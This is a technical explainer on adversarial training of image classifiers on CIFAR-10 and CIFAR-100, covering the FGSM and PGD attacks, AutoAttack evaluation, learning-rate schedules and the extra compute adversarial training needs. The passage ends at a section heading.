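# Why adversarial training takes longer than standard training, and how the learning-rate schedule affects robustness per unit of compute

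## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and learning-rate schedules

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually an image classifier, on inputs altered to make it fail. Networks trained this way keep much of their accuracy when someone tampers with their inputs. Each epoch (one run through the training data) takes several times more computation than in standard training, because a new alteration must be computed each time an image comes up. Each update of the network's weights also brings less progress. How much robustness a given amount of computation produces then depends on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a step the weights take at each point in training. Researchers have published conflicting advice on which schedule is best. Some of the conflict may be real, but experiments can also disagree because they used different compute budgets, attacks, data or rules for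 picking the final network.

### Adversarial examples

Nearly all the evidence comes from two datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and split but 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000.

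A network receives a CIFAR-10 image of a frog as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any of these numbers may change. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight levels on this scale, so a green value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A person still sees a frog in the altered image. If the network classifies it as a truck, the image is an adversarial example.

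Each change is tiny, but an attacker can choose all 3,072 together, each in the direction that does the most harm. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the standard way to read handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of test images correctly before a simple attack and 6.4% after it. The attack had a larger budget than the one for CIFAR-10.

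The experiments repeatedly use two families of network. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input. A WideResNet is a residual network with many more filters in each layer. WRN-28-10, for example, is a WideResNet with a depth of 28 and a widening factor of 10. It has 36.5 million weights, according to *SGDR* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2016).

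### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights of the network, n for the number of training images, x_i for the i-th image and y_i for its correct class. The network's output on that image is f_θ(x_i), and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the output is. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

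Adversarial training puts a second optimization inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The symbol δ_i is the perturbation of image i, a list of 3,072 changes, and the condition under "max" limits the size of each change to at most ε. The inner problem is to find, for each image, the perturbation within this limit that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low under these perturbations. Because the worst perturbation depends on the weights, the procedure has to search for it again whenever the weights change.

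Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on an approximate attack. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes a single step:

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇_x gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every number moves by the full ε. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) uses a variant that starts from a random perturbation within the budget, takes one step of 10/255 and clips each component of the resulting perturbation to between −ε and ε.

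Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps. PGD-K repeats the following update K times, usually from a random start:

$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, often 2/255, and "clip" limits the change to ±ε. Suppose the random start lowers the frog's green value by 3 levels and the gradient keeps pointing upward. The change then runs −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7, and the sixth step, which would reach 9, is clipped to 8. Ten steps of two levels cover 20 levels, and the permitted interval is 16 levels wide, so PGD-10 can cross it and still have steps left to reverse direction.

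An epoch of adversarial training takes extra compute because every attack step needs one forward and one backward run through the network on a batch of images, which together make one pass. After the last step, training treats x + δ as an ordinary image and updates the weights on it. Mądry and colleagues justified this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization which implies that, for a continuously differentiable loss, a small step against the gradient at the worst perturbation also lowers the inner maximum. Real networks violate the assumptions because their activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

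### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, and note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The attack may miss a perturbation that works, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

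A single network can therefore have a different robust accuracy for each attack. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures of PGD partly to its fixed step size. The loss tends to level off after a few steps, so running the attack for longer does not fix the problem. The cross-entropy loss is another cause. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions, so a network can look robust merely because its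 scores are large.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The user sets nothing by hand, so they can't tune the attacks badly, whether on purpose or by accident.

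Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten points. The networks' ranking also changed. A defense by Zhang and Xu had a reported accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 58% for the network in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). Under AutoAttack, Zhang and Xu's defense fell to 36.45% and Rice, Wong and Kolter's network to 53.42%.

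The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy varies, so subtracting a constant doesn't convert one into the other. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured both on the same checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Their ResNet-18 scored 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack, a difference of about five points; for WRN-34-10 the figures were 56.60% and 52.19%. They also trained ResNet-18 with a method that ends the training attack early on some images. This network scored 53.22% under PGD-10, almost the same as the original, but 46.04% under AutoAttack, two and a half points worse. Training methods therefore can't be ranked by comparing a PGD figure from one paper with an AutoAttack figure from another. Even two PGD figures are comparable only if the number of steps, the step size and the number of random restarts match. AutoAttack is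 still the common standard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard built on it, as its reference.

### Gradient descent and the four schedules

The outer problem, finding the weights, is the job of stochastic gradient descent. The training program draws a batch of images, commonly 128, perturbs them, computes the average gradient g_t of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes a step against it:

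$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,g_t$$

The number η_t is the learning rate. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, one epoch takes 391 such updates, and a 200-epoch run takes about 78,000. Most implementations add momentum, which carries 90% of the previous step into the next one.

The common explanation is that a high learning rate moves the weights quickly but keeps them fluctuating, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, while a low rate lets them settle. Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019) note in *Budgeted Training* that deep learning has no consensus on exactly what the learning rate does, but they observed that the gradient over the whole training set shrinks along with the learning rate and vanishes as the rate goes to zero. In the CIFAR-10 run of Mądry and colleagues, the adversarial training loss dropped sharply each time they cut the rate.

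Write T for the total number of epochs, t for the current epoch and η_max for the peak learning rate. Step decay holds the rate constant and multiplies it by a factor γ, usually 0.1, at set epochs. If m(t) of those epochs have gone by,

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\max}\,\gamma^{\,m(t)}$$

Linear decay follows a straight line down to zero:

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)$$

The cosine schedule, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced, falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end:

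$$\eta(t)=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

The one-cycle schedule rises in a straight line to its peak at a fraction a of the run and then falls in a straight line to zero:

$$\eta(t)=\begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{t}{aT} & t\le aT\\[2ex]\eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{T-t}{(1-a)T} & t>aT\end{cases}$$

The following values are for a 200-epoch run. Step decay, cosine and one-cycle use the same settings as Rice and colleagues. Step decay starts at a learning rate of 0.1 with cuts at epochs 100 and 150, cosine starts at 0.1, and one-cycle peaks at 0.2 after two fifths of the run. Linear decay also starts at 0.1.

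| Schedule | Epoch 10 | Epoch 50 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step decay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Linear decay | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Cosine | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| One-cycle | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The step-decay row shows the rate just after each cut. At epoch 150, the one-cycle rate is more than 80 times the step-decay rate. The first 100 epochs account for about 95% of the learning rate summed over the whole run under step decay, and about 58% under one-cycle.

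The names of learning-rate schedules are less standardized than their formulas. Rice and colleagues use "linear decay" for a schedule that holds the learning rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, lowers it to 0.01 over the next 50 and then keeps it there. Wong and colleagues use "cyclic" for a one-cycle schedule that peaks halfway through the run.

Smith and Topin (2017) introduced the one-cycle schedule, which adds a final stretch at very low learning rates, in *Super-Convergence*. To choose the peak rate, they described a range test, in which a trial run raises the learning rate steadily from near zero. The rate that gives the highest test accuracy becomes the peak. With a peak of 3, far above the customary 0.1, a 56-layer residual network reached 92.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 10,000 updates, while step decay reached at most 91.2%, after about 80,000. These results are from standard training,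 and the saving may not carry over to adversarial training.

### Shape and length

The linear, cosine and one-cycle schedules set the learning rate at epoch t as a function of the fraction t/T, where T is the length of the run. Each schedule therefore has a shape, which is the curve over t/T, and a length, which is T. The same is true of step decay if its cuts are at fixed fractions of the run. Changing T stretches or compresses the curve, which changes the learning rate at a given epoch.

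A checkpoint from halfway through a long run therefore differs from the final network of a short run, even after the same number of passes over the data. At epoch 100, a 200-epoch cosine run still has a learning rate of 0.05, half its peak, and its weights have not settled, while a 100-epoch cosine run has reached a rate of zero.

Compressing a learning-rate schedule into fewer epochs can give much higher accuracy than stopping a longer run early. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, with a 200-epoch schedule that cuts the learning rate once, at the midpoint. When stopped at epoch 100, the run had reached 87.46% clean accuracy. Compressing the schedule into 100 epochs, with the cut at epoch 50, gave 93.92%, close to the 94.34% from the full 200 epochs. A run compressed to 20 epochs reached 90.66%, which is higher than the interrupted run achieved with five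 times the computation.

Loshchilov and Hutter saw the same pattern with the cosine schedule. On CIFAR-10, a single 200-epoch decay ended with the lowest error of all their WRN-28-10 schedules, although its error had been the highest at nearly every epoch before the last few. The pattern also appears in language models, where *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) confirms an earlier finding that the cosine schedule performs best only when its length matches the length of training.

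Two similar-looking kinds of graph show accuracy against epochs. Rice and colleagues plot the robust error of a single run during training, so most points on the curve come from a network that is only partly trained. Wong and colleagues train a separate network for each number of epochs N, with a learning-rate schedule fitted to N, and plot only the final results. Only the second kind shows what accuracy N epochs of training can reach.

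### Which weights to keep

In adversarial training, the final weights are often less robust than earlier ones, because robust test accuracy can fall late in a run while robust training accuracy keeps rising. This pattern is known as robust overfitting. Researchers usually respond with early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the checkpoint with the highest value.

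The held-out images should come from a validation set, since picking the best of many checkpoints on the test set overstates robust accuracy. The difference was small for Rice and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 had a robust test error of 46.9% when they chose the checkpoint by validation and 46.7% when they chose it on the test set. Recent papers still select checkpoints by robust accuracy. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports both the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy and the last one, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) selects robust models by PGD-20 accuracy on validation data.

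If early stopping selects the checkpoint from epoch 105 of a 200-epoch run as the best, the compute should still be counted as 200 epochs, unless a rule fixed in advance would have stopped the run sooner.

Weight averaging combines many checkpoints instead of choosing one. Its exponential form, the exponential moving average or EMA, keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and after every update moves it a little toward the current ones:

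$$\bar\theta_t=\tau\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\tau)\,\theta_t$$

The constant τ is just below 1. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or two and a half epochs at 391 updates each; with τ = 0.9999, it covers about 25 epochs. The averaged copy takes no part in training, and maintaining it requires no extra passes. Averaging smooths out the jumps that a high learning rate causes, so it has part of the effect of lowering the rate. The language-model experiments in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* support this. Averaged weights performed well at any point in a run, though somewhat worse than weights from a proper decay.

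### Robust accuracy as a function of passes

Epochs are a poor unit for comparing methods, since an epoch of PGD-10 training costs far more than an epoch of standard training. Running time is no better, because it mixes in the hardware and the number format. Wong and colleagues shortened one 92-epoch run on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, from 52.2 to 38.8 hours simply by switching to lower-precision arithmetic. Passes avoid both troubles as long as the network and the batch size stay the same. The total for a run is

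$$C=\text{epochs}\times\text{batches per epoch}\times\text{passes per batch}$$

and the quantity that matters for the choice of schedule is R(C), robust test accuracy as a function of total passes. A schedule is better than another at a budget C if it gives a higher R there, with the same attack, ε, data, network and rule for keeping weights. Nothing prevents one schedule from winning at a small C and losing at a large one.

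Published experiments are rarely so easy to compare. Pang and colleagues found that 21 adversarial-training papers on CIFAR-10 used runs of 30 to 300 epochs, initial learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3 and batches of 32 to 256 images. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, varied fivefold, and in their own tests a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Step-decay runs also differ in how much training follows the first cut in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues cut the rate at epoch 100 of 200, which leaves half the run at low rates. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) first cuts it at epoch 75 of 100, leaving a quarter, and *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* cuts it at epoch 100 of 110, leaving a tenth or less.

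## What the attack adds to the cost of each epoch

The attack changes only one of the three factors that make up a run's compute, the number of passes per batch. Standard training uses one pass per batch. PGD-K uses K passes to build the perturbation and one more to update the weights, for a total of K + 1. FGSM takes a single attack step, so it needs two passes.

With 391 batches per epoch, standard training takes 391 passes per epoch, FGSM takes 782, PGD-7 takes 3,128 and PGD-10 takes 4,301. A 200-epoch run with PGD-10 takes about 860,000 passes, while a standard run of the same length takes about 78,000 and makes the same number of weight updates. Many papers leave the extra pass out of the count and describe PGD-K training as K times slower.

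### "Free" adversarial training

Backpropagation works from the loss back toward the input and produces the gradient for each layer's weights on the way. Carrying it one step further, to the pixels, costs little, so a single pass can supply both the gradient that updates the weights and the gradient that an attack needs. PGD training uses only one of them in each pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both. Their method begins training with a perturbation δ of zero and handles each batch as follows:

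1. Run the network forward on x + δ, then backward, and keep the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
2. Update the weights.
3. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and clip the result to between −ε and ε.
4. Go back to step 1 with the same images, until the batch has had m updates.
5. Load the next batch, but keep δ as its starting perturbation.

Each step has the full size ε, which is 8 levels, so a pixel's change can only be −8, 0 or 8 levels. If the gradient points upward, the change goes to 8 and stays there until the gradient reverses. One step in the new direction then brings the change to 0, and a second brings it to −8.

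Each update takes one pass, as in standard training, but the network trains on the same images m times in a row. To keep the number of updates fixed, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m, so a budget of 200 epochs with m = 8 covers the data only 25 times. They found that repeating batches reduced clean accuracy even in standard training, slightly at small m and sharply at large m.

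Epoch counts for free training may not be comparable across papers. Wong and colleagues list 80 epochs for a run with m = 8 that goes through the data ten times. *SORA* (2026) lists 10 epochs with m = 8 for its free-training baseline, which is probably the same amount of computation.

On CIFAR-10, free training of a WRN-32-10 with m = 8 took 785 minutes, against 780 for standard training and 5,418 for the PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues, which used a long schedule. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.8% with free training and 45.8% with PGD-7. When Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with both methods on a one-cycle schedule, PGD-7 reached 50.7% in 69 minutes and free training reached 46.2% in 21 minutes, under an attack with 50 PGD steps and ten random restarts. Free training was also less robust on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, where Shafahi and colleagues measured 32.8% under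 PGD-10, against 37.2% for a PGD-2 run that took three and a half times as long.

### Pass counts and measured times

Wong and colleagues timed an epoch of each method on the same model of GPU. Free training took 13.08 seconds, FGSM 25.36 and PGD-7 104.94. That ratio of 1 to 1.9 to 8.0 is close to the 1 to 2 to 8 expected from the number of passes. The absolute times depend heavily on the setup. On the same hardware, the original PGD-7 code of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a different and larger network, took 1,456 seconds per epoch.

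Gupta, Dube and Verma, in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, measured a smaller slowdown than the factor of 11 predicted by the pass count (K + 1) for their PGD-10 attack. They trained for 155 epochs on CIFAR-10 with two V100 GPUs. Adversarial training took 6.2 times as long as standard training for ResNet-50 (6.8 hours versus 1.1) and 6.7 times as long for WRN-28-10 (14.7 hours versus 2.2).

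Much of the difference probably comes from the backward run, which does two calculations in each layer. It works out the gradient for the layer's weights, and it carries the gradient on to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward run, so a weight update costs about three units of work. An attack step needs the gradient only at the pixels. If the program skips the weight gradients during the attack, a step costs two units, and the ratio becomes

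$$1+\tfrac{2}{3}K$$

or about 7.7 for PGD-10. Some work also happens only once per update, however many attack steps come first: loading the images, applying the update and combining the gradients from two GPUs. If this fixed work took between 15% and 22% of the time of a standard update, the ratio would fall to the 6.7 and 6.2 that Gupta and colleagues measured. The ratio of 8.0 in the timings of Wong and colleagues is what one would expect from code that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and throws them away.

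Timings at several values of K give the price of an attack step directly. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues needed 811 minutes for standard training, 2,053 for PGD-2 and 5,157 for PGD-7. These times lie almost exactly on a straight line, 811 minutes plus 621 for each attack step, so one attack step cost 0.77 of a weight update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, trained a 34-layer WideResNet in 1,134 minutes with PGD-3, 1,574 with PGD-5 and 2,713 with PGD-10. That is roughly 457 minutes plus 226 per attack step, or about half an update per step. (Their standard run took only 233 minutes, so it probably had fewer epochs.)

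| Timings from | Network | Attack | K + 1 | Measured ratio | Cost of one attack step, in weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD-7 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | PGD-7 | 8 | 6.4 | 0.77 |
| Gupta and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | PGD-10 | 11 | 6.7 | 0.57 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50 | PGD-10 | 11 | 6.2 | 0.52 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet, 34 layers | PGD-10 | 11 | 5.9 | 0.49 |

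The ratio for Wong and colleagues uses free training as the baseline, and the ratio for Zhang and colleagues uses 457 minutes, the straight line's value at zero attack steps.

These differences cancel when two schedules use the same attack and code, but they matter when the number of attack steps differs or when part of a run uses clean images, as in the delayed adversarial training Gupta and colleagues propose. Counting passes can then overstate the compute an adversarial epoch needs relative to a standard one by nearly a factor of two.

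### Where "3 to 30 times" comes from

The often-quoted statement that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who add that the factor depends on the number of attack steps, K. The two ends of the range match K + 1 for two cases in their paper. They say that their own PGD-2 training takes almost three times as long as standard training (their timings give 2.5) and that PGD-30 training on ImageNet takes 31 times as long.

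*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the ImageNet run. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels in either direction and moved it one level per step, so crossing the permitted interval took about 30 steps. The paper estimates that training required roughly 30 times the computation of standard training. A 101-layer network took about 38 hours to train on 128 GPUs. The upper end of the range is therefore based on the number of attack steps, not on a timed comparison with a standard run.

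The range covers the extra time per update and assumes that both kinds of training make the same number of updates, so it excludes any additional epochs that adversarial training may need. It also excludes some attacks, such as FGSM, which only doubles the time, and PGD on handwritten digits, which *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Bhat, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) puts at roughly 40 times. For the PGD-7 and PGD-10 attacks in the table above, the measured factor is between about 6 and 8.

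### Fewer or cheaper attack steps

The simplest way to reduce the factor is to lower K, but this also reduces robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 39.2% for PGD-3 training, 43.9% for PGD-5 and 47.0% for PGD-10. Going from three steps to five added 4.7 points and took 39% more time, while going from five to ten added 3.2 points and took another 72%. On handwritten digits, Bhat and colleagues found a threshold. Networks trained with four attack steps resisted only the attack used in training, while networks trained with eight steps resisted even 128-step attacks.

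Zhang and colleagues keep the number of steps high and make most of them cheap. Their method, YOPO, relies on the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. Write f₀ for the first layer and p for the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\delta\,\ell = p\cdot\frac{\partial f_0(x+\delta)}{\partial\delta}$$

Nearly all the computation goes into p, which requires a pass through the whole network. YOPO-m-n computes p, holds it fixed for n perturbation steps that involve only the first layer, and does this m times per batch. It then updates the weights with the sum of the gradients from the m perturbations. YOPO-5-3 thus takes 15 perturbation steps for about five full passes, whereas PGD-10 takes ten steps and needs 11 passes. The fixed p becomes slightly out of date as δ changes, so the later steps follow an approximate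 gradient. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) analyzes the convergence of training with these "frozen gradients".

On the WideResNet, YOPO-5-3 reached 48.0% accuracy under PGD-20 in 476 minutes, while PGD-10 training reached 47.0% in 2,713 minutes. YOPO-5-3 was about 2.2 times faster per epoch, but the larger part of this 5.7-fold saving, a factor of 2.6, came from training for fewer epochs. The YOPO networks trained for 40 epochs, with the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 30, and the PGD networks trained for 105, with the first cut at epoch 79. Zhang and colleagues did not report PGD-10 on the 40-epoch schedule, so nobody can tell from their results how much accuracy it would have lost.

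You Only Propagate Once also compares ResNet-18 runs that all lasted 105 epochs, using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of an image differ. TRADES with ten ordinary attack steps took 633 minutes and reached 44.5% robust accuracy, while a YOPO version with three full passes and four faster steps after each took 259 minutes and reached 46.1%. Cutting computation further lowered robust accuracy. A version with two full passes took 218 minutes and reached 42.5%, and on the WideResNet, YOPO-3-5 scored four points lower than PGD-10 training.

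Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, skip calculations inside the network instead. Successive attack steps change the image only slightly, and the inputs to each layer soon settle. In a ResNet-18 with standard training, the input to the last layer changed by 38.5% at the first step they recorded, 19.8% at the next and 10.0% at the one after. Adversarially trained networks showed smaller changes still. Their attack, Spiking-PGD, compares each layer's input $a_t$ at attack step t with its input at the step before, and recalculates the layer only if

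$$\frac{\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|}{\|a_t\|}\ \ge\ \rho$$

Otherwise it reuses the layer's old output. That output has no connection to the new input, so automatic differentiation would return a gradient of zero and the attack would stall. Hou and colleagues restore the gradient manually by taking the gradient at the old output and backpropagating it through the layer as usual.

The threshold ρ starts at 0.1 and falls to zero over 200 epochs of training, so the attack is crude but takes less computation at first, and is exact by the end. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 and then recovered. With a moderate rate of decay, the best robust accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary PGD training, using under 30% of the full-precision operations. The saving in running time is likely to be smaller, because the hand-made gradient still requires a calculation in every layer during the backward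 pass.

### Attacking fewer images

Another approach is to run the full attack on only some of the images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) choose a quarter of each batch, favoring images with a small margin, which is the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other. They attack these images with PGD-10 and train on them along with the whole clean batch. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 40.3% accuracy under PGD-40, while attacking every image gave 38.0% and attacking a random quarter gave 30.2%.

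Attacking only a quarter of the images should cut computation by about two thirds, from 11 passes per batch to 3.75. The clean batch takes one pass, ten attack steps on a quarter of the images add 2.5, and training on the perturbed quarter adds 0.25. The measured time fell only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes, although Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction. One likely reason for the smaller reduction is that the ten attack steps still have to run one after another, and a small batch can leave much of a GPU idle.

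There are also two reasons to be cautious about the accuracy figures. The baseline trained with every image attacked is weak compared with the ResNet-18 of Pang and colleagues, which reached 53.6%, although under the milder PGD-10. The network that Ye and colleagues trained only on clean images scored 11.6% under their attack, whereas Shafahi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both measured 0.00% for such networks under PGD-20. The attack used by Ye and colleagues may therefore have been weaker than one would expect from its 40 steps.

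In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) remove the harder images from training. To find the easy ones, they train a network in the standard way, measure how strongly the loss on each image responds to changes in its pixels, and keep the images with the lowest average over the epochs. Training with TRADES on the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10 gave 48.0% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.3% for a random 60%, and each epoch has 40% fewer batches than with the full dataset. Robust accuracy is probably a few points lower than with the full dataset, since it was still rising with the amount of data when it went from 44.5% on the easiest 40% to 48.0% on the easiest 60%.

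Ye and colleagues concentrate the attack on images near the decision boundary, while Ramesh and colleagues discard many such images. Both results can hold, because the images Ye and colleagues don't attack stay in training in their clean form. But it is still unsettled which images should get the compute.

### Costs outside the epoch

Early stopping requires measuring robust accuracy during training, and each measurement is itself an attack. For example, holding out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and attacking them with PGD-10 after every epoch would add about a tenth to the compute for PGD-10 training. It would add more than half to the compute for FGSM training, whose epochs require much less. Wong and colleagues limited the compute for a similar check by attacking only a small batch of training images. In some runs, Gupta and colleagues instead stopped training once the loss on clean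 images leveled off after the first cut in the learning rate, which requires no attack. This shortened the adversarial training of WRN-28-10 from 14.7 to 10.9 hours without reducing robust accuracy, but they measured the clean loss on test images, which a stopping rule should not use.

The final test can take more computation than the training. Wong and colleagues evaluated their networks with 50 attack steps and ten restarts, which takes up to 500 passes for each of the 10,000 test images, or more than three times the computation of a 15-epoch FGSM run.

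Trial runs add to the total training time. Wong and colleagues tuned the peak learning rate separately for each method, raising it as far as they could before the training loss diverged. They also trained three networks at each run length they compared. Training three networks at each of just 5, 10 and 15 epochs would take 90 epochs in total to arrive at a 15-epoch recipe.

Free training has an additional setting to tune, the number of repeats m, and Gupta and colleagues point out that choosing it may take several runs. Shafahi and colleagues tried four values on CIFAR-10, which took a total of 3,186 minutes. A single PGD-7 run took 5,418 minutes, so counting all four trials reduces free training's speed advantage from sevenfold to 1.7-fold. But PGD training also has settings to tune, and each full-length trial takes as much compute as the final run. Trying five peak learning rates with PGD-10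 takes as many passes as 55 standard runs of the same length.

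## Why each weight update makes less progress than in standard training

Adversarial training would take longer than standard training even if generating the attacks took no compute, because each weight update achieves less. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) compared ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 with different attack budgets ε, where ε = 0 is standard training. All the runs started from about the same loss, which at random weights averaged 2.303 with ε = 0 and 2.307 with ε = 8/255. Both values are close to ln 10, or 2.303, the loss of a network that gives each of the ten classes the same probability. Over the first 2,000 updates (about five epochs with batches of 128), training error fell more slowly in the runs with a larger ε, and the weights stayed closer to their starting values.

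The gap between fitting clean training images and fitting perturbed ones can last for many epochs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 can both fit every clean training image in CIFAR-10, but in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), such networks still misclassified some training images under PGD-10 after 100 epochs of adversarial training. The gap nearly closes with smaller perturbation budgets (ε). *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that a WRN-40-2 reached 100% accuracy on clean training images in 200-epoch runs of both standard training and adversarial training with ε between 1/255 and 4/255. Most of the adversarial runs also passed 98% accuracy on perturbed training images.

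*Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) found that its robust networks needed about as many updates on CIFAR-10 as the standard network. Its perturbations were probably much weaker than 8/255, because the robust networks were more accurate on clean test images, whereas adversarial training at 8/255 lowers that accuracy.

Some of the gap arises because the adversarial objective is harder, not because training is slower. At any given weights, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the clean loss, so an adversarial run may level off at a higher loss even if it gets there just as fast. The slowdown is also less obvious in test accuracy. When Li and colleagues cut standard training of a ResNet-18 from 200 epochs to 20, it kept 96% of its clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues trained a network with PGD-7 for about 40 epochs, and it reached roughly 95% of the robust accuracy that Rice and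 colleagues got from a 200-epoch run, even though it was tested against a stronger attack.

### The perturbations move with the weights

Standard training uses the same images every epoch, apart from random crops and flips. In adversarial training, each update lowers the loss on the current perturbations, and the next attack then searches for the perturbations that increase the loss most under the new weights.

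Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^{θx}), which falls as θ decreases. An attacker who can move x by up to ε will choose 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. As θ passes zero, the worst input jumps from one end of the interval to the other, and the slope of the loss jumps with it:

| Attack | Slope just above θ = 0 | Slope just below θ = 0 |
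|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ε = 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| ε = 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

With ε = 0.6, a step from just above zero is four times as long as a step from just below it. With ε = 1.2, the slope changes sign, so gradient descent pushes θ toward zero from both sides. At θ = 0 the model gives the same output for every input. Similarly, Liu and colleagues proved that once ε is large enough, no linear classifier with three or more classes has a lower worst-case loss than a constant one.

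### Gradient scattering

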